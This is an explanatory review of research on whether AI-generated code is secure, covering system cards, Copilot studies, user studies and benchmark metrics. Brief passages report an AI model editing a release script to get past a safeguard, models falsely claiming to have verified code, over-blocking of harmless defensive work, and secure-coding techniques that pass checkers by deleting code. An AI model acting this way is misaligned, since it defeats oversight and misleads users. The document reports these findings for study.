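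OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The card also has a large chapter on whether Astra stays within the limits its users set.

One category in that chapter is "security weakening". With no added rules about asking for permission, Astra did this in 0.0% of test runs, compared with 8.1% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tests measured what the model did while operating workplace applications for tasks such as email, project management and sales, not whether a program it wrote would resist an attacker.

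OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, the current coding agent, to see what Astra would do in the last step. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, a user wanted to release emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the release, and Astra edited the release script to make an exception. That edit weakens security, but the monitor was meant to flag actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, which would not include an ordinary programming mistake such as a repeated nonce.

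Another OpenAI test, more relevant to whether generated code can be trusted, measured how often a model misled the user at the end of a coding task, for example by claiming to have verified something when it had not. GPT-5.6 Sol did this about four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. An honest report helps a user decide what still needs checking, but a model can truthfully report that insecure code passed all the functional tests. None of the tests in this chapter examines finished programs for security weaknesses.

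Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, does have a section called "Secure and defensive coding". Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser limits and is available only to vetted users. The section reports how often Fable's safeguards wrongly block harmless work, such as writing secure code or fixing a known flaw. Anthropic collected cybersecurity-related sessions with older Claude models and had a language model select the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than two other recent Claude models.

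This result could affect the code that users receive, because on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable blocks. The result does not show whether either model's code is secure. The card lists many coding benchmarks, but no other heading in its table of contents mentions secure code.

Anthropic does measure in detail how well Mythos 5.1 finds and exploits flaws. In one test, the model received crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and had to turn them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without some of the browser's usual defences. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. In another test, it searched for unknown flaws in open-source software and found at least one way to cause a memory error in 78.7% of trials. Codex was far less capable, and did worse than rudimentary scanning tools.

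A model this good at breaking software may still write insecure code. It can probably identify many common mistakes, and a user can ask it to check its own code for them. But the distinction that Chen and colleagues drew for Codex still applies, because a model may be able to write secure code and not do so when the prompt asks only for code that works. It can also miss flaws when asked to look for them. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a news article about research on safer prompts, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 documented cases in which the model overlooked security issues in software it examined, or falsely claimed to have verified the software.

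The exploitation tests are also limited mostly to bugs that crash a program or corrupt its memory, which a tester can confirm automatically. A program that encrypts messages in the insecure ECB mode does not crash, so even a near-perfect score on these tests gives little reason to expect the model to avoid ECB.

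## What did independent security tests of Codex-based tools find?

Chen and colleagues had called for a larger study of common vulnerabilities, and one appeared about two months after GitHub launched Copilot. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested the Codex-based preview version and found that about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. Papers from 2026 still cite that figure, although GitHub has since replaced the model.

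### How Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot

The team started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and wrote three scenarios for each weakness they could test. Each scenario is a short, unfinished program that Copilot has to complete. The program does not contain the weakness, but someone who thinks only about making it work could easily add it. For example, one scenario is a Python function for a web page that must check whether an email address is in a database and, if so, unsubscribe its owner. Code that does this correctly could still allow SQL injection.

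The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each scenario and inserted each one into the program. They fixed trivial errors, such as a missing brace, and discarded duplicates and programs that still would not compile. They checked most of the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and the others by hand, mainly where security depended on context unavailable to CodeQL, such as which types of uploaded file are dangerous.

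The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and counted it as vulnerable only if it definitely had that weakness. If Copilot's code built a dangerous SQL command but ended before the line that would send it to the database, they counted the program as safe.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* uses 89 scenarios, which produced 1,689 valid programs. The main part covers 18 weaknesses in C and Python. One smaller part varies the wording of a single prompt, and another tests Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

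| Part of the study | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main part, C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50%) |
| Main part, Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38%) |
| Variations of one SQL prompt | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
| Chip design in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) |

In the main part, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable, and all but one of the 54 scenarios produced at least one vulnerable program. In 24 scenarios, Copilot's highest-confidence program was vulnerable. That program matters most because Copilot shows it directly in the editor, where a novice may simply accept it.

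One of these top suggestions, in C, converted numbers to text and stored each result in a 32-character space. The longest possible result needs 48 characters, so a large enough number would overwrite neighbouring memory, but the code would still pass a functional test that used 3.14.

### Why 40% is not the rate for working code

Pearce and colleagues chose scenarios where weaknesses were likely, so 40% is not an estimate for code in general. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test by Siddiq and colleagues, who ran Copilot on HumanEval and used a static analysis tool called Bandit to check the code. They found certain weaknesses in only around 2% of cases. HumanEval problems, such as adding up elements of a list, offer few chances to write insecure code. The difference between 2% and 40% probably comes mostly from the choice of tasks.

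*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined generated code that people had put into their projects, rather than code generated for invented scenarios. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that it found weaknesses in about 30% of snippets, a figure that also covers code from two other assistants. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers could include only code they could identify as generated.

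The other big limitation is that Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked. Suppose that, of 100 programs, 40 are vulnerable and 50 work. The share of working programs that are vulnerable could be anywhere from 0%, if all the vulnerable programs are broken, to 80%, if they all work. So the study can't show how often code that passes functional tests is insecure.

A later benchmark, CodeGuard+, adds the missing unit tests. According to *RESCUE* (2025), a paper on generating secure code, the benchmark includes the earlier scenarios among its 94. Each scenario has both unit tests and CodeQL checks, so researchers can count the programs that pass both.

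Some of the study's choices also make its 40% figure too low. Many unfinished completions counted as safe, as did programs with a serious flaw other than the one being tested. CodeQL can miss real flaws or flag safe code.

### Copilot imitated the code around it

In one part of the study, the team used 17 versions of one prompt, varying the code around a task prone to SQL injection. This part is arguably more informative than the headline figure because it helps test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that Codex imitates insecure code.

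With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the team added another, securely written database function, none of 18 programs was vulnerable. When the added function was vulnerable, 17 of 18 were. Copilot could write the secure version, but whether it did depended heavily on the code already in the file.

Mentioning security in the prompt did not help. With the phrase "in a secure manner" in the comment, 10 of 25 programs were vulnerable, and with a note that an SQL injection flaw had been fixed, 12 of 25 were. When the top of the file named a well-known Python developer as the author, 4 of 25 programs were vulnerable, compared with 11 of 24 when it named Pearce himself. With samples this small, these differences could be chance, but the contrast between 0 of 18 and 17 of 18 is too large to be chance. That contrast is good evidence for the imitation explanation, though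 only for one weakness in one language.

### The same scenarios on a newer Copilot

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios on a later version of Copilot. By then, GitHub had added a filter against common insecure patterns, including SQL injection and passwords written directly into the code. Of the 411 programs Copilot generated, 112 (27.25%) were vulnerable. Its most confident suggestion was vulnerable in 5 scenarios, compared with 11 in the original study.

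The earlier rate was 38.35%, not the 36.54% given in the replication. The difference comes from one scenario, for which the replication lists 1 vulnerable program out of 22 and the original lists 11 out of 21. The improvement was therefore slightly larger than Majdinasab and colleagues reported.

The results were also uneven. The three scenarios about passwords written into the code produced no vulnerable programs, down from 23 of 65. But in three scenarios about reading untrusted data in the YAML format, which can let an attacker run code, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57. One of the SQL injection scenarios also got worse, despite the filter.

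Some of the change may come from differences in the testing rather than in Copilot. Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer version of CodeQL, which could not run some of the original custom checks, and they removed duplicates more strictly. They also did not test whether the programs worked, so a tool can improve its score on a test like this by writing code that doesn't work. In one password-storage scenario, most of the new Copilot's solutions contained errors, and the researchers marked them as not vulnerable.

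### Perry and colleagues: less secure answers with an assistant

A programmer can reject or repair a bad suggestion, and might have made the same mistake alone. In a study described by Majdinasab and colleagues, Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the code leading up to real vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in 33% of cases and the later fix in 25%. The researchers had picked only cases in which a person made the mistake, so the human failure rate was 100% by design and the results don't show that Copilot is safer than people.

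Assigning programmers at random to work with or without an assistant makes for a fairer comparison. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* with 47 people, most of them university students. They gave 33 of them an assistant running the Codex model codex-davinci-002, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the internet and had up to two hours. The researchers graded each answer by hand for correctness and security, so their study, unlike the Copilot studies, can show how often working code was secure. In this table, an answer counts as secure only if it had no security mistakes.

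| Task | Worked, with assistant | Worked, without | Worked and secure, with | Worked and secure, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 45% | 36% | 6% | 21% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 52% | 64% | 24% | 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 15% | 21% | 0% | 7% |

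On the encryption task, 22 people with the assistant wrote working code. Twelve of these programs used an unsafe cipher, mode or library, and some of the ciphers were as weak as swapping each letter for another. Three more had lesser mistakes, such as encryption that did not detect tampering, and seven were secure. In the group without the assistant, 11 people wrote working code, and only one of them used an unsafe cipher, mode or library.

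The assistant gave one participant code that used AES in EAX mode, a form of authenticated encryption. The code encrypted the message correctly but didn't return the tag needed to detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code.

The signing task used ECDSA, a method for proving who sent a message. Each signature needs a secret number, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the signing key. Of the 18 participants who had the assistant and wrote working code, one had a secure answer. The other 17 used a poor source of randomness, usually because of the library the assistant had used. The assistant often used libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant added a missing import to the assistant's code, wrote tests to check that it signed messages correctly, and submitted it when it passed, although it was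 insecure.

The statistical evidence in Perry and colleagues' study is weaker than their summary, "significantly less secure" code, suggests. Several individual differences were significant, including those in the use of insecure encryption (p = 0.017) and vulnerability to SQL injection (p = 0.041). But when the team combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the effect of the assistant just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056). The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points of that group's results.

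### Sandoval and colleagues: little difference in C

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The program stored the items in a linked list, where each item holds the memory address of the next. Programmers easily make memory errors with this structure. Half of the participants received suggestions from a smaller Codex model, code-cushman-001, as they typed. All 58 had a set of basic functional tests to run.

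Three of the researchers read every submission together and marked its weaknesses, which took 66 person-hours. They counted a weakness as severe if it was on MITRE's top 25 list. People with the assistant completed more functions and had slightly fewer severe weaknesses per line of code.

The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. They concluded that the assistant raised the rate of severe weaknesses by no more than 10%. The result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% margin is a convention from medicine, and the team says software security has no agreed equivalent.

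The small difference also reverses when severe weaknesses are counted per function instead of per line. People with the assistant had 2.24 severe weaknesses for each function that passed the tests, compared with 2.14 for people without it.

The functions that passed the functional tests had about as many severe weaknesses as all the functions that compiled, which averaged 2.21 with the assistant and 2.09 without. Passing the tests was therefore no sign of security in either group. Many of these weaknesses were missing checks for an empty memory address, which an attacker might not be able to exploit. Others were more serious, such as writing an item's name into a space that a long name would overflow.

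The team also traced each weakness in the assisted group to its origin. Participants had typed about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the weaknesses, so the model's code was roughly as flawed as theirs. Participants and the model also reinforced each other's errors. One participant received 69 suggestions containing the same memory error, accepted 5 of them, and submitted a program with 4 instances of it.

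### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The different tasks are probably the main reason. To encrypt or sign a message securely, a programmer has to know a rule or choose the right library, and someone without an assistant may come across a warning while reading the documentation. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant were less likely to search the internet. People make memory errors in C even when they know the rule, so looking things up helps less.

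The results on C support this explanation. Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security on their own C task, the only one of their five tasks that gave no evidence of harm.

The studies also differed in the model, the time allowed and how people received suggestions. Perry and colleagues note that Sandoval's team used a less powerful model with fixed settings. Perry's participants had to write a request in a separate window and copy the answer across, which might encourage people to accept a whole solution at once. Neither team varied these factors separately, so it's unclear how much each mattered.

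The two results may not conflict. Perry and colleagues' combined estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be small, and Sandoval and colleagues studied only one program in one language. The evidence that Codex made programmers' code less secure is fairly good for cryptography and databases, but weak for C.

### Later user studies

Newer studies of other tools have not found that assistants make code less secure overall. According to a summary by Mousavi and colleagues, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) found that 25 participants wrote more secure code with Copilot on the harder of two C problems, and about equally secure code with or without it on the easier one.

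Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 freelance and other developers build part of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They gave each working solution one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 2.07 for free Gemini, 2.26 for paid Gemini and 1.81 for no AI, and the differences were not statistically significant.

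Gemini seems to have helped developers with a well-known problem that the task made obvious, but hardly at all with one they could overlook. About 19% of the developers with Gemini stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without it. In both groups, about 95% failed to protect the site against forged requests, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send a command that the visitor never intended.

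Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers each attempt two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and everyone's code worked. The other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account, and 20 of 22 developers wrote working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker intercepting the connection could present a certificate for a different site.

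### Confidence in insecure code

In Perry and colleagues' study, people with the assistant rated their answers on every task as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to give the least secure answers. On the task about opening files from one folder, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

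Some of these comparisons involve very few people. On the encryption task, participants who gave insecure answers rated the security of those answers at 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it. But only two people without the assistant had answers in the "insecure" category.

Mousavi and colleagues' results suggest that developers can be overconfident about their code's security even without an assistant. On the connection task, 3 of the 22 developers without Copilot recognized that their code was insecure, as did 1 of the 22 with Copilot. On the Gmail task, 5 without Copilot and 2 with it did. Most developers in both groups failed to recognize the problem, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

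Few users asked for security. About 1% of the prompts in Perry and colleagues' study mentioned it. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that security would be evaluated, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with and observations of 15 professional engineers, concludes that assistants do not apply security constraints unless told to.

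Asking for secure code helped more with GPT-4o than with the first Copilot, though only for some flaws. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated encryption protocol, but only 42% of those where the code didn't check the server's name. In the Gmail code, it never mentioned the missing `state` parameter, which protects users against forged requests.

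## How is the security of generated code measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

Pearce and colleagues mostly used CodeQL, a static analysis tool, to judge Copilot's code, and another tool might have given a rate of insecure code far from their 40%. Kadam cites a comparison in which Bandit, another static analysis tool, flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same code. A published rate of insecure code therefore depends on the method used to judge the code as well as on the model that wrote it. Researchers have used static analysis, model checking, live attacks, language models and human reviewers, and each method is prone to different kinds of mistakes.

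### Static analysis

A static analysis tool checks code against a set of rules. The simplest rules match text in the code, such as any call to the C function `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking that it fits. Other rules trace data through the program. For SQL injection, a rule might look for a path from user input to a database command with no step that makes the input safe.

These tools are fast, can examine code that doesn't run, and can check paths through a program that no test follows. But they find only what their rules describe. If the user's text reaches the database through a library that the tool's rules don't cover, the tool misses the flaw. If the programmer made the text safe in an unusual way, the tool may raise a false alarm.

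CodeQL can miss most of the vulnerabilities that people find by hand. SecurityEval is a benchmark of 130 tasks, each aimed at one type of weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that when its developers gave the tasks to Copilot, CodeQL found the target weakness in 18.46% of the programs (about 24), while manual inspection found it in 73.84% (about 96). Kadam cites a similar result for Java, where CodeQL detected 27 of 120 manually confirmed vulnerabilities.

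*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger benchmark from Meta with its own detector, which has 189 rules for 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The team first used the detector to find insecure lines in open-source code. In one kind of test, the model has to continue from the ten lines before an insecure line. In the other, a language model turns the insecure code into a plain English request, which the model under test has to fulfil. The detector then grades the answers. Because the tests are built from code the detector flagged, they leave out any insecure code it can't recognize.

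To check the detector, the team labelled 50 completions in each language by hand. They found that 96% of the completions it flagged were insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure ones (its recall). Across the seven models tested, it flagged 30% of completions on average. If its error rates were the same for all of these completions, the true share that were insecure would be about 36%.

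*CWEval* later reported a much less favourable result. It reran the detector on 1,916 samples that CyberSecEval had labelled vulnerable, and the detector flagged only 562 (29%). Kadam, who reports both results, points out that neither is an independent audit. The benchmark's own developers did the first check, and the second used extracted snippets.

CyberSecEval has no functional tests. It scores the quality of each answer by comparing it with the original code using BLEU, the measure of overlapping word sequences that Chen and colleagues had rejected. Because the original is the insecure code the detector found, a model that reproduces the insecure line gets a higher quality score. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that better coding models tend to suggest insecure code more often. They based this partly on the fact that models with higher BLEU scores did worse on security, but some of that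 pattern may come from how they measured quality.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker treats a program's inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make something go wrong. Consider this piece of C, where `n` comes from a user:

```
char buf[8];
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    buf[i] = 'x';
```

The array has eight places, numbered 0 to 7. A functional test with `n` set to 3 fills the first four and passes. The checker writes out the loop a fixed number of times, called the bound, and converts the result into a logical formula. A program called a solver then looks for a value of `n` that makes the code write outside the array. The solver finds `n` = 8 if the bound is nine rounds, but misses the flaw if the bound is five.

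When this kind of tool reports a problem, it gives a specific input that triggers it, but a result with no reported problems covers only runs within the bound. In the largest study of this kind, which Santos de Moura and colleagues summarize, Tihanyi and colleagues checked 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62.07% vulnerable, with only minor differences between models. The figure is a minimum because a program with no reported problems could still have a flaw that the checker didn't reach.

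A checker like this works best for rules that apply to any C program, such as never writing outside an array. It cannot detect that ECB mode is a bad choice, or that the wrong users can read a file, unless someone specifies these as properties to check. It can also raise alarms that don't matter in practice. If other code guarantees that `n` is never above 7, but the checker is run on only these three lines, it will still report `n` = 8. Even when a memory error is genuine, an attacker may not be able to reach or exploit it. The 62% is therefore a rate of detected weaknesses in C programs that compile, which makes it hard to compare with Pearce and colleagues' 40%.

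### Attacks on the running program

A dynamic security test avoids some of these problems because a program fails only if it does something insecure when it runs. CWEval's tasks cover 31 types of weakness in five languages. Each security test runs the program on an input designed to trigger one weakness, and CWEval records the security and functional test results separately.

Such tests have to accept any good response to an attack, and often there are several. A program that receives a malicious file name could raise an error, return nothing or strip out the dangerous part. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes an effort to rebuild SecurityEval with tests that run the code. For each task, annotators wrote a secure program and kept revising until it passed every test and an insecure version failed at least one security test. They dropped five tasks because the descriptions allowed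 secure solutions that differed too much from each other.

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole applications. In each task, a model writes the backend of a website, the part that runs on the server and answers requests. The 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a forum or a shopping cart, with 14 web frameworks in six languages. The tests contact the finished application only through its public interface, so the same tests work in every language.

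One scenario is a calculator. A model might write it with Python's `eval`, which runs any text it receives as code. The functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and expects 5, which `eval` returns. One attack sends a Python command instead of a sum, and the server runs it. Another sends `10**10**10`, a number with ten billion digits, to tie up the server. Some other attacks also inspect what the application leaves behind, such as badly stored passwords in its database.

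Vero and colleagues call the result an upper bound on security, because a program that withstands every attack may still have a flaw nobody tried to exploit. Security experts wrote the attacks, starting from flaws they suspected. They then refined the list by examining solutions from GPT-4o and from people, partly with a commercial static analysis tool. The benchmark could therefore overstate the security of code from a newer model that makes different mistakes.

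Dynamic tests can also fail a good program. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to fix three of CWEval's tests before using them. They also warn that several of its weakness types have only one or two tasks, so a model's result on one type may reflect those tasks more than the weakness. In another benchmark, DualGauge, researchers examined 120 failed C++ programs by hand and found that 22 had failed only because the test machine lacked a library.

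### Language models and people as judges

A program's output doesn't always show whether an attack worked. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two programs that receive a malicious file path, return nothing and exit normally. One rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed. On a machine where the file existed, the second program might have returned it.

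DualGauge has 307 tasks, each with functional and security tests. Each security test specifies an attack and what that attack must not achieve. A program passes if the attack fails, whatever defence it uses. A language model judges whether the attack succeeded, based on the program, the attack, the output, a record of which lines ran and the required outcome.

Patir and colleagues compared the judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5 nano, with human labels on 307 cases, about half of them security tests. People agreed with 90.6% of the judge's passes, and the judge passed 88.5% of the cases that people passed. Two stronger models did about equally well. On a scale that combines both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, the judge scored about 0.92 on input validation but only 0.67 to 0.75 on SQL injection and code injection, which had only five or six cases each. When the team simulated the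 effect of these errors on the benchmark's ranking of models, the top model almost never changed. So the judge seems good enough to rank models, but its verdict on any one program could easily be wrong.

Language models did far worse when researchers simply asked them to find vulnerabilities. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) compared three static analysis tools and two language models with the researchers' manual review of a sample of generated Python programs. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but its counts add up to 42, with 21 programs judged vulnerable and 21 judged secure.

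| Oracle | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts could not separate secure programs from insecure ones. Qwen was nearly as unreliable, and once reported that a program leaked secrets through its log, though the program had no log. The static analysis tools rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the flaws.

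DualGauge's judges are newer models, which may explain part of the difference. They also had a much easier task, because they knew the attack and could see what the program did. Even so, irrelevant details can affect a judge's scores. Kadam cites an experiment in which every language model tested scored code differently after superficial edits, such as renaming variables.

All these error rates are calculated by assuming that human reviewers are right, but reviewers can disagree. Dai and colleagues had at least two authors examine each reported vulnerability, with a third to settle disputes. Yet one of their main examples of a flaw that CodeQL missed is a function that runs a backup script and logs the result. They count it as a vulnerability because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run whatever script the caller provides, so whether this is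 a flaw depends on who can choose the script. A reviewer who assumed a different attacker might have agreed with CodeQL.

### Why the same program has to pass both kinds of test

If a benchmark measures only security, a model can get a perfect score by writing empty functions, because they have no security weaknesses.

Until recently, researchers mostly measured functionality on one set of tasks and security on another. Functional benchmarks such as HumanEval rarely involve security, and most security benchmarks had no functional tests. A model could therefore score well on both by writing working code for the simple functional tasks and useless code for the security tasks.

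This does seem to happen. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a model was asked to write a function that creates files containing random numbers. Its program worked but had path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The researchers then applied CodeGuard+, a technique for making generated code more secure (not the benchmark of the same name in the previous section). The new program would pass any security test, because it contained only an import line and the function's first line.

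CWEval raises a similar concern about SafeCoder, a method of training models to write secure code. When security and functionality were measured on separate benchmarks, a model trained with SafeCoder wrote much more secure code and seemed to lose no functionality. CWEval suggests that the model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all, while still doing well on other tasks.

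Joint metrics deal with this by counting a program only if it passes both kinds of test. For each task, let n be the number of samples, p the number that pass the functional tests, and b the number that pass both the functional and the security tests. CWEval's func@k is the same as pass@k, with p as the number of successes. Its joint version replaces p with b:

func-sec@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n−b, k) / C(n, k)

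This is the estimated chance that at least one of k samples is both working and secure. Other benchmarks use the same formula under names such as sec_pass@k and secure-pass@k. Santos de Moura and colleagues also use two measures from earlier work by Cannavale and colleagues:

functionality-security gap = func@k − func-sec@k

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

For the conditional rate, they sum p and b over a group of tasks, such as all tasks for one weakness or one language.

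Suppose a model generates 100 samples for a task, of which 80 work and 50 also pass the security tests. Then func@1 is 0.80, func-sec@1 is 0.50, and the gap of 0.30 means that 30% of all samples work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. This rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how likely a program that passed the functional tests is to be insecure.

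The gap can be misleading on its own. If a weaker model produced 40 working samples out of 100, 25 of them secure, its gap would be only 0.15. But 15 of the 40 working samples would be insecure, which is also 37.5%, so its working code would be just as risky.

Scoring programs on both function and security can also change how models rank. CWEval found that Llama 3.1 70B was more likely than Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce at least one working program in ten attempts, but less likely to produce one that was also secure.

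A secure program can get a low joint score because it fails functional tests. DualGauge gives models only a plain English description, without details such as the function's name or the output format. Its developers examined 15 functional failures and found that 14 had the wrong form of output rather than a wrong computation. Dai and colleagues argue that requiring every functional test to pass is too strict, because a nearly correct program can still save a developer time. They propose a score that gives insecure programs zero and secure programs credit for the share of functional tests they pass. A secure program that passes a share s of its tests gets (eˢ − 1)/(e − 1) points, where e is about 2.718, so passing half the tests earns 0.38 of a point.

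### What happened to claimed security gains under joint scoring

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, a 2026 software engineering conference paper by Dai and colleagues, mainly re-evaluates four techniques for making generated code more secure. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model further on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks each next piece of text and adds security advice to the prompt. PromSec checks the code with an analysis tool such as Bandit and rewrites the prompt until the tool finds nothing wrong.

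The team used two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. For one of them, SecCodePLT, they had a language model write the missing functional tests. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found nothing. These are the results for one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the other set, BigCodeBench:

| Share of programs | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bearer finds nothing | 64.5% | 73.3% |
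| Bandit finds nothing | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Pass all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Pass all functional tests, and no tool finds anything | 32.2% | 24.5% |

The last row shows that PromSec left the developer with fewer programs that both worked and looked secure, although the first two rows alone would suggest that it made the code more secure. The gap narrowed from 0.19 to 0.07, and the share of working programs with a flagged weakness fell from 37% to 23%. Both of these measures improved even though there were fewer usable programs, which is a good reason to report func-sec@k alongside them.

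Most of the other results were similar. On BigCodeBench, every technique except CodeGuard+ lowered the joint score. PromSec cut it by more than half for two of the models. CodeGuard+ raised it for two models and lowered it for two others, but it had an unfair advantage. Its prompts must include advice about specific weaknesses, and the researchers chose that advice after seeing which weaknesses the analysis tools had found in the model's original code.

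The team then examined insecure programs that had worked until a technique made them "secure". PromSec, used with a model called DeepSeek-Coder, produced 63 of these, and in 92% of them it had simply removed the vulnerable code. SVEN produced 69, and had removed the vulnerable code in 75% of them. A few of the new programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" over and over. The techniques also sometimes added flaws. One program had copied a spreadsheet safely, but CodeGuard+'s version used a system command that an attacker could hijack with a malicious file name.

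The study has important weaknesses. Its joint scores depend on the same three analysis tools that missed most of the flaws in its manual check, so the true joint scores may be even lower. The models were mostly small or old, and the SecCodePLT tasks were so hard that GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of them, which leaves little room for any technique to show an effect. But the main finding, that many of the apparent gains came from broken code, doesn't depend much on the tools' accuracy.

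*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. CodeQL classified 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure, but only 15.5% also worked and passed every analysis tool. For SafeCoder, the figure fell from 54.6% to 10.2%, and for SVEN from 66.3% to 7.0%. The paper concludes that static analysis overstates security by 7.4 to 21.6 times. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it also includes functionality. Between 37% and 60% of the programs didn't work, and a tool that finds no weakness in a broken program isn't necessarily wrong.

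Some techniques also train or correct a model using the same tool that later grades it. PromSec can keep rewriting until the code passes Bandit, so passing Bandit afterwards is weak evidence that the code is secure. Kadam recommends that every evaluation include at least one measurement that the technique didn't use. In his own tests of many techniques, those meant to improve security reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

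### Is one success in k the right standard?

Func-sec@k, like pass@k, requires only one good sample out of k. In *CIPHER*, a benchmark of generated cryptographic code, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong standard for security. A developer who generates several programs can run them and keep one that works, but most developers can't reliably tell which is secure without an expert's help. Manolov and colleagues add that "one vulnerability is enough" for an attacker, and that a fixed key in one sample is exploitable even if the others are fine.

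They prefer the vulnerability rate, the share of all generated programs with at least one vulnerability. They say a model with a rate of 70% is unsafe to use without review, no matter how often it could produce a good program after several tries.

The point about choosing between samples is convincing. Most of the developers that Mousavi and colleagues studied didn't recognize that their own code was insecure. The point about attackers is weaker, because a flaw can do harm only in a program that the developer keeps.

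A large k can make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use. In the example above, with 80 working samples and 50 that are also secure, func-sec@5 is about 0.97 and func@5 is almost exactly 1. The gap shrinks from 0.30 at k = 1 to 0.03 at k = 5, though the samples are the same. A developer who accepts the first working program still has a 37.5% chance of getting an insecure one.

The vulnerability rate is flawed too, because it doesn't consider whether the code works. It also depends on a judge, in this case GPT-4o, which missed about 15% of the vulnerabilities in a sample that experts had checked.

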